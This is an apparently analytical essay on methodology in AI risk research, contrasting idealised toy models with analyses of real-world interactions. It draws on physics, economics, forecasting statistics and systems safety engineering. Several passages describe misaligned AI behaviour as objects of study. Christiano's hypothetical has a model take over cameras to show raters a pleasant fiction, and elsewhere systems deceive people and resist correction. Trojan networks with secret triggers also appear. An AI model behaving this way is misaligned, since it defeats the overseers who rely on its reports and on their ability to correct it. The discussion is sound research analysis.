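# Idealised models and real-world interactions in the analysis of AI risk

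## What it means to isolate an effect

AI risk researchers study how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm, up to human extinction, and what would make that harm less likely. They disagree about where the danger lies and how to study it. Some study one cause at a time, in a simplified mathematical model or a controlled test. Others expect the harm to arise from interactions among AI systems, companies, governments and users, which they think a simplified study leaves out. The vocabulary of this dispute comes from older sciences, and physics has the clearest example.

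The textbook formula for falling bodies is s = ½gt², where s is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 32 feet per second per second. For a bowling ball dropped from a roof 64 feet up, it gives a fall of two seconds. Strictly, the formula describes a fall in a vacuum, and the air around the building presses on the ball at about 15 pounds per square inch, but a stopwatch would still show something very close to two seconds. The formula also gives two seconds for a feather dropped from the same roof through the same air, but that answer is useless because the feather takes much longer to land.

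So whether it is safe to ignore air pressure of fifteen pounds per square inch depends on what is falling and how far. Even for the bowling ball, the formula fails if the drop is from 30,000 feet. It predicts that the ball will speed up all the way down, but a real ball reaches its top speed long before it lands. The assumption of a vacuum is false in all these cases but causes large errors in only some of them.

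### The basic terms

The *target system* is the part of the world that an analyst wants to learn about from a model or test. Here it is a ball, a roof and the air between the roof and the street. For AI risk it might be a single AI system, or the whole industry together with the governments that oversee it. Two analysts who pick different targets can reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

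An *idealisation* is a deliberate false assumption that makes a model easier to solve or understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the example of a physicist who treats an ice rink as frictionless, although real ice has a little friction. An *abstraction* leaves a feature out without asserting anything false about it. For example, a model of the planets may give their positions over time and omit their colour and chemistry.

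*Abstraction, Explanation, and Effective Field Theories* (2025) distinguishes abstraction by plain omission from abstraction by aggregation, in which the modeller combines several things into one larger component. An analyst who treats "the AI industry" as a single actor is aggregating, which removes any rivalry among the companies from the model. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the rivalry matters to what the analyst is trying to explain.

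In practice, idealisation and abstraction can be hard to tell apart. Some philosophers, including Nancy Cartwright and Uskali Mäki, allow that an abstraction can introduce a falsehood by neglecting a factor that has a causal effect. The falling-body formula, for example, has no term for air. One reader may take the formula to leave air resistance open, and another may take it to assume that air resistance is zero, but both will calculate two seconds for the feather and be wrong. An analyst who applies a model's output to the world is in effect assuming that none of the factors it omits makes an important difference.

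An assumption like that needs a defence. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (2026) argues that checking an idealisation means justifying its use, and that philosophers have set an impractical standard by demanding much more. On that view, we can trust an equation that ignores air resistance for a bowling ball without adding the air back in, as long as we can give a reason for leaving it out. We can easily get that reason by dropping a bowling ball and comparing the time it takes to fall with the equation's prediction.

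A *toy model* is a very simple model that shows one mechanism, with little attempt to match the target system in detail. George Akerlof's well-known 1970 model of the car market explains the price difference between new and used cars entirely by sellers knowing more than buyers about the car on offer, and leaves out everything else that affects car prices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, toy models usually predict poorly and seem to serve other purposes. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes them as keeping only the elements essential to a theoretical question, and says researchers have long relied on them where full-scale models or direct experiments are impractical or impossible. This fits AI risk fairly well, but analysts of AI risk disagree about which elements are essential.

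### Two meanings of "first-order"

People who isolate an effect often say they are looking for the "first-order" effect. The phrase has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

In discussions of policy, a *first-order effect* is the direct effect of one factor, with other factors held fixed and before anything reacts to it. If a government bans a hazardous industrial process, the first-order effect is that factories in that country stop using it. Some of the firms may then move abroad in response. The essay *complex systems are hard to control* includes firms that relocate to avoid regulation in its examples of systems that adapt to attempts at control, along with pathogens that evolve drug resistance.

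*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) offers researchers a questionnaire about how their work bears on existential risk, with separate questions on "direct effects" on particular hazards and "diffuse effects" on background conditions, such as safety culture or the cost of safety features. One completed copy deals with adversarial training, a method that trains a neural network on inputs altered to fool it. The direct effect is a network that is harder to fool. But the method also reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs and makes training considerably more expensive, and according to the answers, most real-world image classification did not use it for these reasons. Even a perfect laboratory measurement of the direct effect would not show how few engineers would adopt the method despite these drawbacks.

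The mathematical meaning has nothing to do with reactions. To approximate a smooth curve near some point a, one starts from its value there and adds a correction proportional to the distance h from that point, then a correction proportional to h², and so on:

f(a + h) ≈ f(a) + f′(a)h + ½f″(a)h²

The term in h is called first-order, or linear, because h is raised to the first power. An effect can be second-order in the policy sense but first-order in this mathematical sense, as when firms leave the country in strict proportion to the severity of the ban.

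"First-order" doesn't mean "largest" in either sense. A reaction can outweigh the effect that set it off: if the ban drives production to a country with dirtier factories, total pollution may rise. The linear term is sure to outweigh the later corrections only close to the starting point, and only where it isn't zero. At the bottom of a valley the slope is zero, so the second-order term accounts for nearly all of the climb over a short step in any direction. Physicists call the largest terms "leading-order", and which terms are largest depends on the range. In x³ + 5x + 0.1, the linear term is the largest at x = 2, where it is 10 and the cubic term is 8, but at x = 10 the linear term is 50 and the cubic term is 1,000.

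Confusion arises because scientists and engineers often call something "a higher-order effect" when they mean that it is too small to matter. An analyst who writes that, to first order, AI risk depends on one factor could be making a claim about what happens before anyone reacts, about the algebra of an approximation, or about the size of the effects. Only a claim about size can justify ignoring the other effects.

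### Interaction, with numbers

In the technical sense, an *interaction* occurs when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. *Bayesian estimation of the measurement of interactions in epidemiological studies* gives the standard medical example: smoking and asbestos together cause more lung cancer than the sum of their separate effects, and reducing either one also reduces the risk attributable to the other. This sense is narrower than the everyday one, in which people and machines "interact" whenever they deal with each other. Two companies can deal with each other daily without interacting in the technical sense, if the harms they cause simply add up.

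A made-up formula shows what is at stake. Let x be the harm that flawed AI systems would do in the hands of careful operators, and y the harm that careless operators would do with sound AI systems. Suppose total harm is

H = x + y + xy

where xy is the extra harm that arises when flawed systems and careless operators come together. No data stand behind this formula, and the units are arbitrary. The table sets x and y equal and raises both.

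| x and y, each | Separate harms, x + y | Interaction, xy | Total, H | Interaction as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 5% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 33% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| 10 | 20 | 100 | 120 | 83% |

When both factors are 0.1, an analyst who drops the interaction misses 0.01 of a total of 0.21, which few real measurements would detect. When both are 2, the same omission from the same formula misses 4 out of 8. Someone who had only seen cases like the top row would have good evidence that the harms just add, and would predict a total of 4 instead of 8 when both factors grew twentyfold.

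The example also shows that the two meanings of "first-order" can give different values. At x = y = 2, the linear term for x in an expansion around zero is 2. But if somebody repairs all the flawed systems while the operators stay as careless as before, harm falls from 8 to 2, so the direct effect of x, with y held fixed and nobody reacting, is 6. To define an effect, one therefore has to state the level at which the other factors are held fixed.

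There is a further complication, which *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out. Whether an interaction is present, and how large it is, depends on whether one compares effects by adding or by multiplying. Add 1 to both sides of the formula and it factorises:

1 + H = (1 + x)(1 + y)

At x = y = 2 this is 9 = 3 × 3, and on a multiplicative scale no interaction remains. A number of epidemiologists have argued that the additive scale makes more sense, and for harm they seem to be right, since lives and money add. Still, the factorised form should somewhat reassure anyone who prefers to isolate effects. A researcher who measured x alone and y alone, and got 2 each time, could reach the correct total of 8 given the right rule for combining them. Simply adding the two measurements would give the wrong total, even though each measurement was sound.

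When both factors are small, the rule for combining them hardly matters. This is similar to near-decomposability, where the parts of a system affect one another so weakly that researchers can study each part separately over short periods. For AI risk, the hard part is finding out which row of the table describes the world.

### Why AI risk is harder than a falling ball

Anyone who doubts an idealisation about falling bodies can test it. In 1991 the philosopher Ronald Laymon described a successful test as one in which a system's behaviour gets closer to the ideal behaviour as the real situation gets closer to the ideal one. A physicist can pump the air out of a chamber a little at a time and watch a feather's fall get closer to what the formula predicts. Some systems don't meet this condition because they behave differently at the limit from how they behave anywhere near it, but physicists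 can often find out whether a system is one of them.

No such procedure exists for the worst outcomes of AI. No one can stage a global catastrophe under varying conditions to see which factors mattered, and after an irreversible one, nobody would be in a position to use the result. Researchers can study the many small failures, but they then have to extrapolate to large ones, which means moving from the top row of the table to the lower ones.

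AI systems also change quickly, so measurements of them can go out of date in a way that measurements of g do not. A new system may have abilities or tendencies that its predecessor lacked, and an interaction that was negligible in the old system may matter in the new one. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* argues for research on detecting anomalies on the grounds that it is difficult to make systems safe without knowing what they can do or how they differ from previous models, and that new goals may emerge in them.

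People can also change their behaviour in response to a prediction, which a falling ball cannot do. A forecast that AI will cause a certain harm by a certain year may lead to a law that prevents the harm, or may persuade a rival company to hurry. If the harm doesn't occur, it is hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong or people heeded it. People may also respond in ways the speaker did not intend. In one example from *complex systems are hard to control*, a government campaigns for conservation. Workers whose jobs depend on non-renewable fuels resist the campaign, and fashion brands borrow its message to make their products look greener than they are.

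### Isolation on paper and in the laboratory

A theorist can isolate an effect by assumption, for example by leaving air resistance out of the equation for a falling body. An experimenter has to remove the air physically, by pumping it out of a chamber.

A theorist can isolate an effect perfectly on paper, and anyone can check that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but there is no guarantee that the assumptions resemble the target system. An experimenter works with a real object, which can behave in ways nobody assumed, but the isolation may be imperfect and the test conditions may differ from the conditions of use. For example, engineers who tow a 1:100 model of a ship through water measure the resistance on a real hull. They cannot multiply it by a hundred to get the resistance on the full-sized ship, because the relation between the two is nonlinear and complicated enough to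 need its own study.

Both kinds of isolation occur in AI risk. A formal model might represent an AI system as a perfectly rational agent with a fixed goal and derive what such an agent would do. A controlled test puts an actual AI system into an artificial situation. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* discusses one such test, Jiminy Cricket. Its makers labelled the actions in 25 text-based adventure games as morally good or bad, so that researchers could measure how often an AI agent behaves badly while playing. According to the questionnaire completed for Jiminy Cricket, the games offer few opportunities to seek power, one of the behaviours that worry people most. A good score is evidence about an agent's conduct in the games, and how far it holds in the setting of interest is a question of external validity.

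Analysts of AI risk handle real-world interactions in three ways. Some isolate an effect by studying one mechanism at a time, in a model or test simple enough to understand fully, and add complications only afterwards. Others include the interactions from the start because they agree with the textbook chapter *Complex Systems* that AI systems and the societies around them can't be understood by examining their components in isolation. Still others combine models that differ in realism and put most trust in the conclusions that hold when the simplifying assumptions change.

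## The case for isolating one effect in an idealised model

Researchers who isolate one effect know that their models are false, but they defend the practice on three grounds. People can understand a simple model. Building one can expose confused ideas before anyone has a system to test. And where data are scarce, a simple model often predicts better than a detailed one.

### Understanding

In 1826 the German landowner Johann Heinrich von Thünen tried to explain why farmers grow different crops at different distances from a town. He imagined one city in the middle of a flat, equally fertile plain, with no rivers and no trade with the outside world. The only thing that varies on this plain is the cost of carting a crop to market. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a hectare of vegetables earns 100 at the city gate, less 10 for every mile of carting, and a hectare of grain earns 60, less 2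 a mile. At distance d the two crops earn the same when

100 − 10d = 60 − 2d

so d = 5. Farmers grow vegetables within five miles of the city and grain from there out to 30 miles, where carting eats up everything the grain earns. The result is a set of rings around the city.

The philosopher of economics Uskali Mäki uses Thünen's plain to explain what he means by isolation. No real region is flat, uniform and cut off, but these false assumptions isolate the effect of distance from the effects of soil, rivers and foreign trade, much as an experimenter isolates an effect with a vacuum pump. Mäki concludes that a model full of false assumptions can still be true about the one mechanism it isolates.

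A scientist who has simplified a problem enough to solve it should then add back what was removed, one piece at a time. The philosopher Ernan McMullin described this method in 1985 and called it *Galilean idealisation*. Thünen did this when he added a navigable river to his plain. If river freight costs a tenth as much as carting, the two crops earn the same on the riverbank at 50 miles, where 100 − d = 60 − 0.2d. The vegetable ring stretches into a long strip beside the water.

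McMullin's own example was Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom. Bohr held the nucleus still, as if it were infinitely heavy, and had the electron obey Newton's mechanics. A real hydrogen nucleus is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, so it wobbles a little, and allowing for this changes the energies by about 0.05%. Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity in 1916. His version correctly predicted that some lines in hydrogen's spectrum split into close groups, and it reduces to Bohr's model when the electron moves much more slowly than light. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* points out that this gave physicists a reason to trust Bohr's model, because its main results had not depended on leaving relativity out. McMullin went further and concluded that if a model keeps improving as people put the details back, it probably had something right about the structure of the atom to begin with.

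Michael Strevens, another philosopher of science, sees no need to put the details back, because he thinks an explanation should keep only what made a difference to the thing explained. When a brick breaks a window, we can leave out the brick's colour and replace its exact weight with "heavy enough", because the window still breaks. On this view, a modeller who sets air resistance to zero for a bowling ball is telling the reader that air made no difference. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes a similar view held by Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober. They allow a biologist to explain a trait with a model that represents natural selection correctly but falsely assumes there is no migration or random drift, as long as correcting the false assumptions would barely change the prediction.

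Robert Batterman and Collin Rice go further in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014). They deny that a simple model explains by sharing features with its target. Their main example models a fluid as particles that hop around a hexagonal grid according to a simple rule. The model is a caricature of any real fluid, but averaging over patches of the grid gives the correct parabolic pattern of flow through a pipe, fastest in the middle and slowing towards the walls.

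Batterman and Rice have an explanation for why the grid model resembles real fluids, which *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* sets out and defends. Physicists have a mathematical procedure that replaces each small block of a system with an average. When they apply it to the whole range of possible fluids, the details that distinguish one fluid from another drop out, and many different fluids end up at the same point as the grid model. This shows that those details don't matter to the flow. Without the procedure, the resemblance could be a coincidence, and nobody would know how far to rely on it. AI risk has no such procedure, so anyone who claims that a toy model of an AI race captures what matters, whatever the companies involved are like, is asserting what physicists can demonstrate for fluids.

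Simple models are also easier to understand, which is an advantage whichever of these philosophers is right. As a model of a complex system becomes more complete, it becomes harder to understand, until it is as hard to understand as the system itself. John Dutton and William Starbuck named this Bonini's paradox, after Charles Bonini, who published a computer simulation of a firm in 1963. If someone simulated every AI company, regulator and user, and the simulation ended in disaster, they would still have to work out why, probably by switching off parts of it one at a time. *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022) makes the related claim that scientists ought to neglect some features, because too much information hides the patterns we need to see. Bonini's paradox is only a problem for people who want to understand the system, though. A weather forecaster can use a model too complex for anyone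 to understand, as long as its forecasts continue to be accurate.

The main objection is that the omitted factors are hard to put back. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, looked at how economists apply their models and found that "other things being equal" covers three different assumptions: that some factors are absent, that some are too small to matter, and that some are present but constant. The factors assumed absent cause the most trouble. There may be too many to list, and they may depend on one another, so that adding them changes what the model already contains. Even Thünen's river could do this, because a river attracts a second town, and then "distance to the city" is no longer a single number. Knuuttila and Morgan also cite Batterman's complaint that it is odd to justify a false assumption by the prospect of removing it later.

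*De-Idealizing De-Idealization* replies that modellers don't have to restore every detail they left out. Sommerfeld still treated the proton as having no inner structure, and physicists had no theory of that structure until much later, yet they had good reason to trust Bohr's model within certain limits. This seems right for physics, where Sommerfeld could compare each change to the model with measured spectral lines. But someone who adds rivalry between companies to a model of AI risk can only check on paper whether the conclusion survives, and has no comparable measurements to test it against, so they learn primarily about the model.

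### Clearing up concepts before systems exist

Proponents of the second argument accept that limitation. They say the field is still too confused for realistic models to be useful, and that it will become less confused by working on simplified problems.

The best-known statement of this is *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky. He co-founded its publisher, MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which spent many years on the mathematics of alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend. In the dialogue, people have aeroplanes but no theory of gravity or orbits. Beth's institute works on how to get a rocket to the Moon. Alfonso thinks pilots can aim at the Moon and steer as they go, and he can't see why Beth studies imaginary cannonballs.

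Yudkowsky's character Beth wants to know whether an ideal cannon, on a perfectly round Earth with no air, could fire a ball that circles for ever. She doesn't know the answer, but Yudkowsky's readers do, and it follows from the formula for falling bodies. A ball falls 16 feet in its first second, however fast it is moving sideways. The Earth's surface curves 16 feet below the horizontal over about 4.9 miles. So a ball that covers 4.9 miles in that second is no closer to the ground at the end than at the start, and the same is true of every second after that. No real cannon could do this, and real air would stop the ball. But satellites in low orbit travel at roughly that speed, and anyone who has followed the calculation understands what an orbit is.

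Beth defends her work in three ways. First, her simplified calculations already suggest that pointing a rocket at the Moon won't get it there, and real-world complications are unlikely to make the trip easier. Second, she says that a fully realistic problem is too hard to reason about. With realistic air friction and varying acceleration, her colleagues can't even prove that a rocket won't fly round the Earth in a perfect square. Third, she says that simple models are precise enough for people to correct one another. When she asks Alfonso to sketch his rocket's path, he says only that it goes from the Earth to the Moon, which is too vague for anyone to find a mistake in.

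Beth then makes a much stronger claim. If an idea seems certain to work under good conditions, she would give it about an 85% chance under the best ones. If it merely seems plausible and nobody has managed to refute it, she puts its chance at roughly zero. This is false as a general rule about engineering, since people built working steam engines long before they had a theory of heat. But early engineers could watch a boiler burst and build a better one, whereas Beth suspects that steering fins stop working high up, so a rocket badly off course can't turn back. Her rule is more believable where the first serious failure is also the last, and people in this field disagree about whether AI is like that.

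In *Unbounded analysis*, Yudkowsky defends simplifying a problem by asking what a program would do with unlimited computing power. His example is chess. In an 1836 essay, Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that a person was hiding inside a supposed chess-playing machine, but he also argued that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that gears can do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the last, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board.

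In 1950, Claude Shannon showed that a program could find the best chess move by following every legal line of play to its end, seeing which lines win, and working backwards. The number of lines is finite because a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. No computer could finish the search, and it took another 47 years and several new ideas before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion. But Shannon understood what kind of work a chess program has to do, which Poe had missed. Without that understanding, more computing power wouldn't have helped Poe. Yudkowsky concludes that if you can't solve a problem with unlimited computing power, you can't solve it with a real computer either.

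The counterpart of the cannonball in AI is the "tiling agents" problem, which is to describe the simplest AI system that can design its own successor and would, by its own reasoning, choose one with the same goals. An easy answer is for the system to simulate the successor exactly and look at what it does. But a system has to be bigger than any program it simulates exactly, so each generation would be weaker than the one before. Yudkowsky therefore required the system to approve its successor on general grounds, without knowing each action in advance. Nobody then had a full solution, even with unlimited computing power, and he took this as a sign that the simplified problem had kept something puzzling. The theorems on when an ideal agent would seek power come from the same style of work.

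*Unbounded analysis* describes how this approach can go wrong. Because nobody can run the programs, some mistakes survive that a computer would have exposed at once. A theorist can also simplify away the thing that was confusing, or put it into a term in the equation without saying how to calculate that term. Yudkowsky thinks a paper that was very easy to write is a warning sign of either mistake.

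Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, also works with pen and paper but uses simple cases differently. He proposes a way of training an AI system and looks for a plausible story in which the training leads to what he calls egregious misalignment, where the system strategically deceives people and resists correction. If he finds such a story, he rejects the proposal and tries to think of a better one.

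One proposal is to train a model to predict what a set of cameras would show after each possible plan, have people rate the predicted videos, and carry out the plan with the best rating. In Christiano's story of how this fails, the model understands the world better than the raters do, and one possible plan quietly takes control of the cameras and shows a pleasant fiction. The fiction looks better than any real future, so the system picks that plan. Christiano doesn't claim that this would certainly happen, or to know when it would. For his purposes, it is enough that the story contradicts nothing he knows about the world.

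His next proposal gives the raters AI assistants to point out what they have missed. It fails if the model's knowledge is too complicated to break into pieces that the assistants can handle. He then considers training only on models of the world that people can understand, and tests this proposal by imagining an AI that predicts everything by simulating atoms. That scenario is impossible, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains that same computer. Christiano therefore tries a milder version, in which the AI's concepts are merely simpler or stranger than ours, and finds that the proposal still has a problem.

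Toy cases need to establish less here than they do in Yudkowsky's work. Christiano wants a method that works in every plausible situation, so a single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a method does, and it only has to be possible, not typical. Christiano put the chance of finding a method that survives such counterexamples at 25–50%. He also thought there was perhaps an even chance that no big theoretical insight would come and that only experiments would matter.

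Christiano and MIRI both think that a very capable AI could have worthless goals, that it would try to acquire resources whatever its goals were, and that patching one failure tends to produce another. They disagree about "messy" AI, meaning systems such as neural networks, which engineers find by automated search without designing how they reason. MIRI's theorists wanted to work out the principles of good reasoning before building a system on them, so that they could explain why it does what it does. They said that if a neural network does the reasoning, the confusion about how good reasoning works remains, hidden inside the network. Christiano expects good reasoning to be messy in its details, much as biology is, and takes the success of deep learning as evidence for this. He would rather start with whatever technique works best and look for an aligned version that is nearly as efficient,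 or for a clear reason why no such version can exist.

Critics of the second argument say that the rocket story is circular. Readers know about orbits, so they know that Beth has picked the right simplification, but a real theorist doesn't know that. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope objects to Yudkowsky's habit of comparing AI with fields such as rocket science. He also rejects the comparison with computer security, because a system in training doesn't face an adversary to the same extent, and he thinks raising children is a better analogy. Deep learning is also awkward for Yudkowsky because engineers have trained networks to do many things that nobody could have written a program for, even for a computer of unlimited power.

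Beth already replies to this in the dialogue, admitting that the cannonball might teach her nothing and that researchers can't tell in advance which questions will matter. A MIRI theorist can answer the point about deep learning by saying that engineers know how well a network performs on their tests, which is different from knowing what it is trying to do. That gives some reason to think concepts are needed, but it doesn't show that cannonball problems supply them. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares later regarded their own past alignment research as a failure and knew of no new direction they found promising. Christiano's use of toy cases looks less open to methodological doubt, because a toy case used as a refutation only has to be possible, while a solution found in a toy world still has to carry over to the real one.

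### Detail adds error when data are scarce

The third argument is about prediction and comes from statistics. Suppose a quantity is 1 at time 1, 2 at time 2, and so on, but an analyst measures it with small errors and records 1.2, 1.8 and 3.3. The best-fitting straight line is y = 1.05x, which misses all three points. A quadratic curve has an extra number to adjust, and y = 0.45x² − 0.75x + 1.5 passes through all three exactly. At time 10, when the true value is 10, the line predicts 10.5 and the quadratic predicts 39.

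This is *overfitting*. The quadratic has treated the measurement errors as if they were part of the pattern. Statisticians divide the expected error of a prediction into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Apart from noise, which nobody can remove, a model's prediction error comes from bias and variance. Adding detail usually reduces bias, which is the error from the model's false assumptions, but it usually increases variance, which is how much the prediction would change if the analyst had collected different data.

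An estimate can therefore be more accurate when it leaves out an effect known to be real. In the earlier formula for harm, H = x + y + xy, at x = y = 2, the interaction contributes 4 to a total of 8. An analyst who drops the interaction makes a squared error of 4² = 16. If the data are so poor that an estimate of the interaction is typically off by 6, including it gives a squared error of 6² = 36, and the analyst does better to drop it. With enough data to bring the typical error down to 1, including it gives a squared error of only 1. In a simple case like this, leaving out a real effect improves accuracy whenever the effect is smaller than the typical error in estimating it.

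In *Simple versus complex forecasting* (2015), Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong reviewed 32 papers containing 97 comparisons between simple and complex forecasting methods. The balance of evidence did not favour complexity in any of the papers. In the 25 papers that gave numbers, the complex methods had 27% more error on average.

That is a large difference, but the review has limits. Green and Armstrong counted a method as simple if the people using the forecast could easily understand it, which is partly a matter of judgement and isn't the same as having few adjustable numbers. Both had argued for simple methods for years. The review also compared forecasts that could eventually be checked against outcomes, unlike forecasts of a catastrophe that has never happened.

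Complex methods can also outperform simple ones when there is plenty of data. In the M5 forecasting competition of 2020, contestants predicted the sales of thousands of products at Walmart shops. The best entries used machine learning and comfortably beat the simple benchmarks. This broadly fits the statistical argument, because more data reduces variance, but it means that "simple is better" holds only under certain conditions.

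For AI risk, the more serious objection is that squared error treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad. Dropping the interaction from the formula always underestimates harm, and the shortfall grows from 4 to 100 as x and y each go from 2 to 10. Someone trying to prevent a catastrophe might accept a worse average error to avoid such underestimates. A defender of simple models can answer that high stakes don't improve poor data. If analysts can't measure an interaction, they can leave it out of the central forecast and report separately how bad things would be if it were large. In practice, forecasters often include the uncertain effect in the model.

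In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems overtake the best human programmers in 2027. The timelines model behind it extended a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of tasks that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes. The forecasters gave considerable weight to a curve on which each doubling of this length takes 10% less time than the one before.

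That small assumption has a big effect. If the first doubling takes time T, then all the later ones together, however many there are, bring the total to only

T(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

If the first doubling takes six months, the length of task that AI systems can manage becomes infinite in five years, whether today's systems can manage tasks of one minute or one hour.

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the model, arguing that the forecasters had given little justification for this curve, that it matched METR's past measurements poorly, and that the starting point had far too little influence on the answer. Quite different curves could also fit the few available points about equally well but give very different dates.

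The forecasters accepted some corrections but defended the general shape of the curve. They argued that an AI system able to do any task a person can do, however long, would have no upper limit on task length. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such a system is coming, the trend has to bend upwards at some point. This is a good argument for an eventual bend, but it gives no reason for the bend to start now or for the figure to be 10%.

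In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model, which put the full automation of coding a few years later than the old one had, mainly because it assumed AI would speed up AI research less before that point. The new model was no simpler, and it still depended on quantities that nobody had measured well. Extending METR's trend as a plain exponential would take fewer assumptions, but it would still assume that the doubling time stays the same well beyond the data.

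## The case for keeping real-world interactions in the analysis

Analysts who want to keep real-world interactions in the analysis argue that some harms come from how the parts of a system interact, rather than from any single part. If AI risk is like that, someone could study every part carefully and still not foresee the harm. These analysts can still accept that simple models are easier to understand and often forecast better.

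### Feedback, thresholds and emergence

In 2008 a group of Japanese physicists reported an experiment with 22 cars on a 230-metre circular track. They asked the drivers to keep to about 30 km/h and a safe distance. Traffic flowed freely for a while. Then small differences in speed grew until some cars had to stop, and a jam travelled backwards round the track, although nothing was blocking the road. A researcher who had tested each driver alone would have seen only smooth driving.

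The jam is an *emergent property*, a property of the whole that none of the parts has by itself. It comes from *feedback*, in which an effect acts back on its own cause. One driver brakes slightly, the driver behind brakes a little harder to be safe, and on a circular track the disturbance eventually returns to the driver who started it. Below a *threshold* number of cars, the gaps between them absorb the disturbance.

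Something similar could happen among AI companies. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one company drops a week of safety testing, and that each of two rivals drops r weeks for every week the other drops. The second company cuts r weeks, the first responds by cutting another r², and so on. In total, the first company drops

1 + r² + r⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − r²)

weeks. If r is 0.5, that is 1.3 weeks, and if r is 0.9, it is 5.3. If r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the companies keep cutting until no testing is left. The direct effect of the first decision is one week in all three cases, so a study of the direct effect couldn't tell them apart.

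This argument is slightly awkward for people who distrust simple models, because the formula is itself a toy model. Many of the best models in the sciences of complex systems are toy models too. In 1995, members of the same Japanese group had predicted such jams from a model in which each driver only adjusts speed to the gap in front. Epidemiologists can find the threshold at which a disease starts to spread by sorting a population into people who can catch it, people who have it and people who have recovered.

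I think the best reply is that these models leave out nearly everything except the feedback loop. The traffic model has no engines, weather or destinations, but it keeps the drivers' responses to one another. On this view, simplifying is fine as long as the analyst keeps the connection that produces the harm. But the analyst has to know which connection that is, and people usually find out by watching the real system.

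*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* uses this point against researchers who try to design a perfectly safe AI on paper, using an idealised model of advanced AI. Its appendix on abstract research argues that theorists who run no experiments are slow to find their bad ideas and will probably miss crucial variables that people discover only by working with real systems. Even a good theoretical design would arrive late, and engineers would have to fit it to a system they had already built. The theorists also want zero risk, which no hazardous industry has ever achieved.

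Some of this argument has weak support. John Gall's *The Systems Bible*, a half-humorous collection of maxims from 1975, is the source for the claims that people discover the crucial variables by accident and that every complex system that works evolved from a simple one that worked. The point that people are slow to discover which ideas are bad is stronger, and Yudkowsky concedes much of it when he says that mistakes survive in programs nobody can run.

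The same appendix recommends "microcosms", small problems that share important features with the future ones, rather than maximum realism. One example is a *trojan*, a neural network that behaves normally until it encounters a secret trigger, which researchers can study as a small version of an AI that hides what it will do later. The appendix warns that a problem that includes every futuristic complication may be too hard for current methods. Yudkowsky's character Beth gives much the same reason for studying cannonballs, but researchers can run a trojan and observe its behaviour. The appendix also grants that philosophical work can clarify goals and reveal possible failures.

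Another objection is that "everything interacts" doesn't tell a researcher what to study. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* answers with a list of factors that have contributed to accidents in many industries. The list includes pressure from competitors, the cost of safety features, alarm fatigue (operators start ignoring alarms after too many false ones) and *safety culture*, the attitudes towards safety among the people who build and run a system. It narrows the search but mostly doesn't rank the factors.

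How the factors combine can help with the ranking. One formula in the same guide is

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

A chemical company can use less dangerous chemicals, build its plant far from towns, or give its workers protective clothing. The guide uses the multiplication sign only to show that the factors interact. If we take it literally, the formula supports specialising in one factor, because someone who reduces the hazard to zero has removed the risk whatever happens to the other two.

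Working on several factors is more worthwhile when several things all have to go right. Suppose a safety method works with probability 0.9, the leading company uses it with probability 0.5, and its rivals then follow with probability 0.5. The chance that all three happen is 0.225. A perfect method would raise this only to 0.25, but increasing the probability that the leading company uses the existing method to 0.6 would raise it to 0.27. Someone who studied only the method would put their effort in the wrong place. Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities for AI.

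### Safety as a property of the whole system

Safety engineers reached a similar position by investigating accidents. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators, managers and rules, rather than of any single component.

The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 is a standard example. Investigators thought the most likely cause was a brief false signal from sensors in the landing legs, which engineers knew could occur as the legs unfolded. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The sensors and the software both did what their specifications required, so testing each against its own specification would have found nothing wrong.

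Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, applies Leveson's view to the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts had published a few days earlier. He objects to how the report defines "system" and "safety". The report defines a system as one or more AI models plus components such as a user interface or a content filter, which leaves out the user. It defines safety as avoiding harmful outputs, which he considers closer to reliability, meaning how consistently a component does its job.

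Following Leveson, Dobbe argues that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Accurate facial recognition can help a government persecute people, and greater reliability makes it more effective at this. Airlines, meanwhile, fly safely with weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong, because crews get new measurements during the flight and train for sudden changes. So when the experts report that no current method reliably prevents unsafe outputs, Dobbe sees two options: designing the surrounding system so that a bad output does no damage, or not using the model there.

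He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, which goes further than his argument supports. A brake pad isn't safe by itself either, but a manufacturer can test whether it crumbles when hot and, if it does, reject it for every car. Similarly, a model that gives a working recipe for a dangerous virus to anyone who asks would be a bad component in almost any system. The facial recognition example also depends on counting deliberate misuse as a safety problem.

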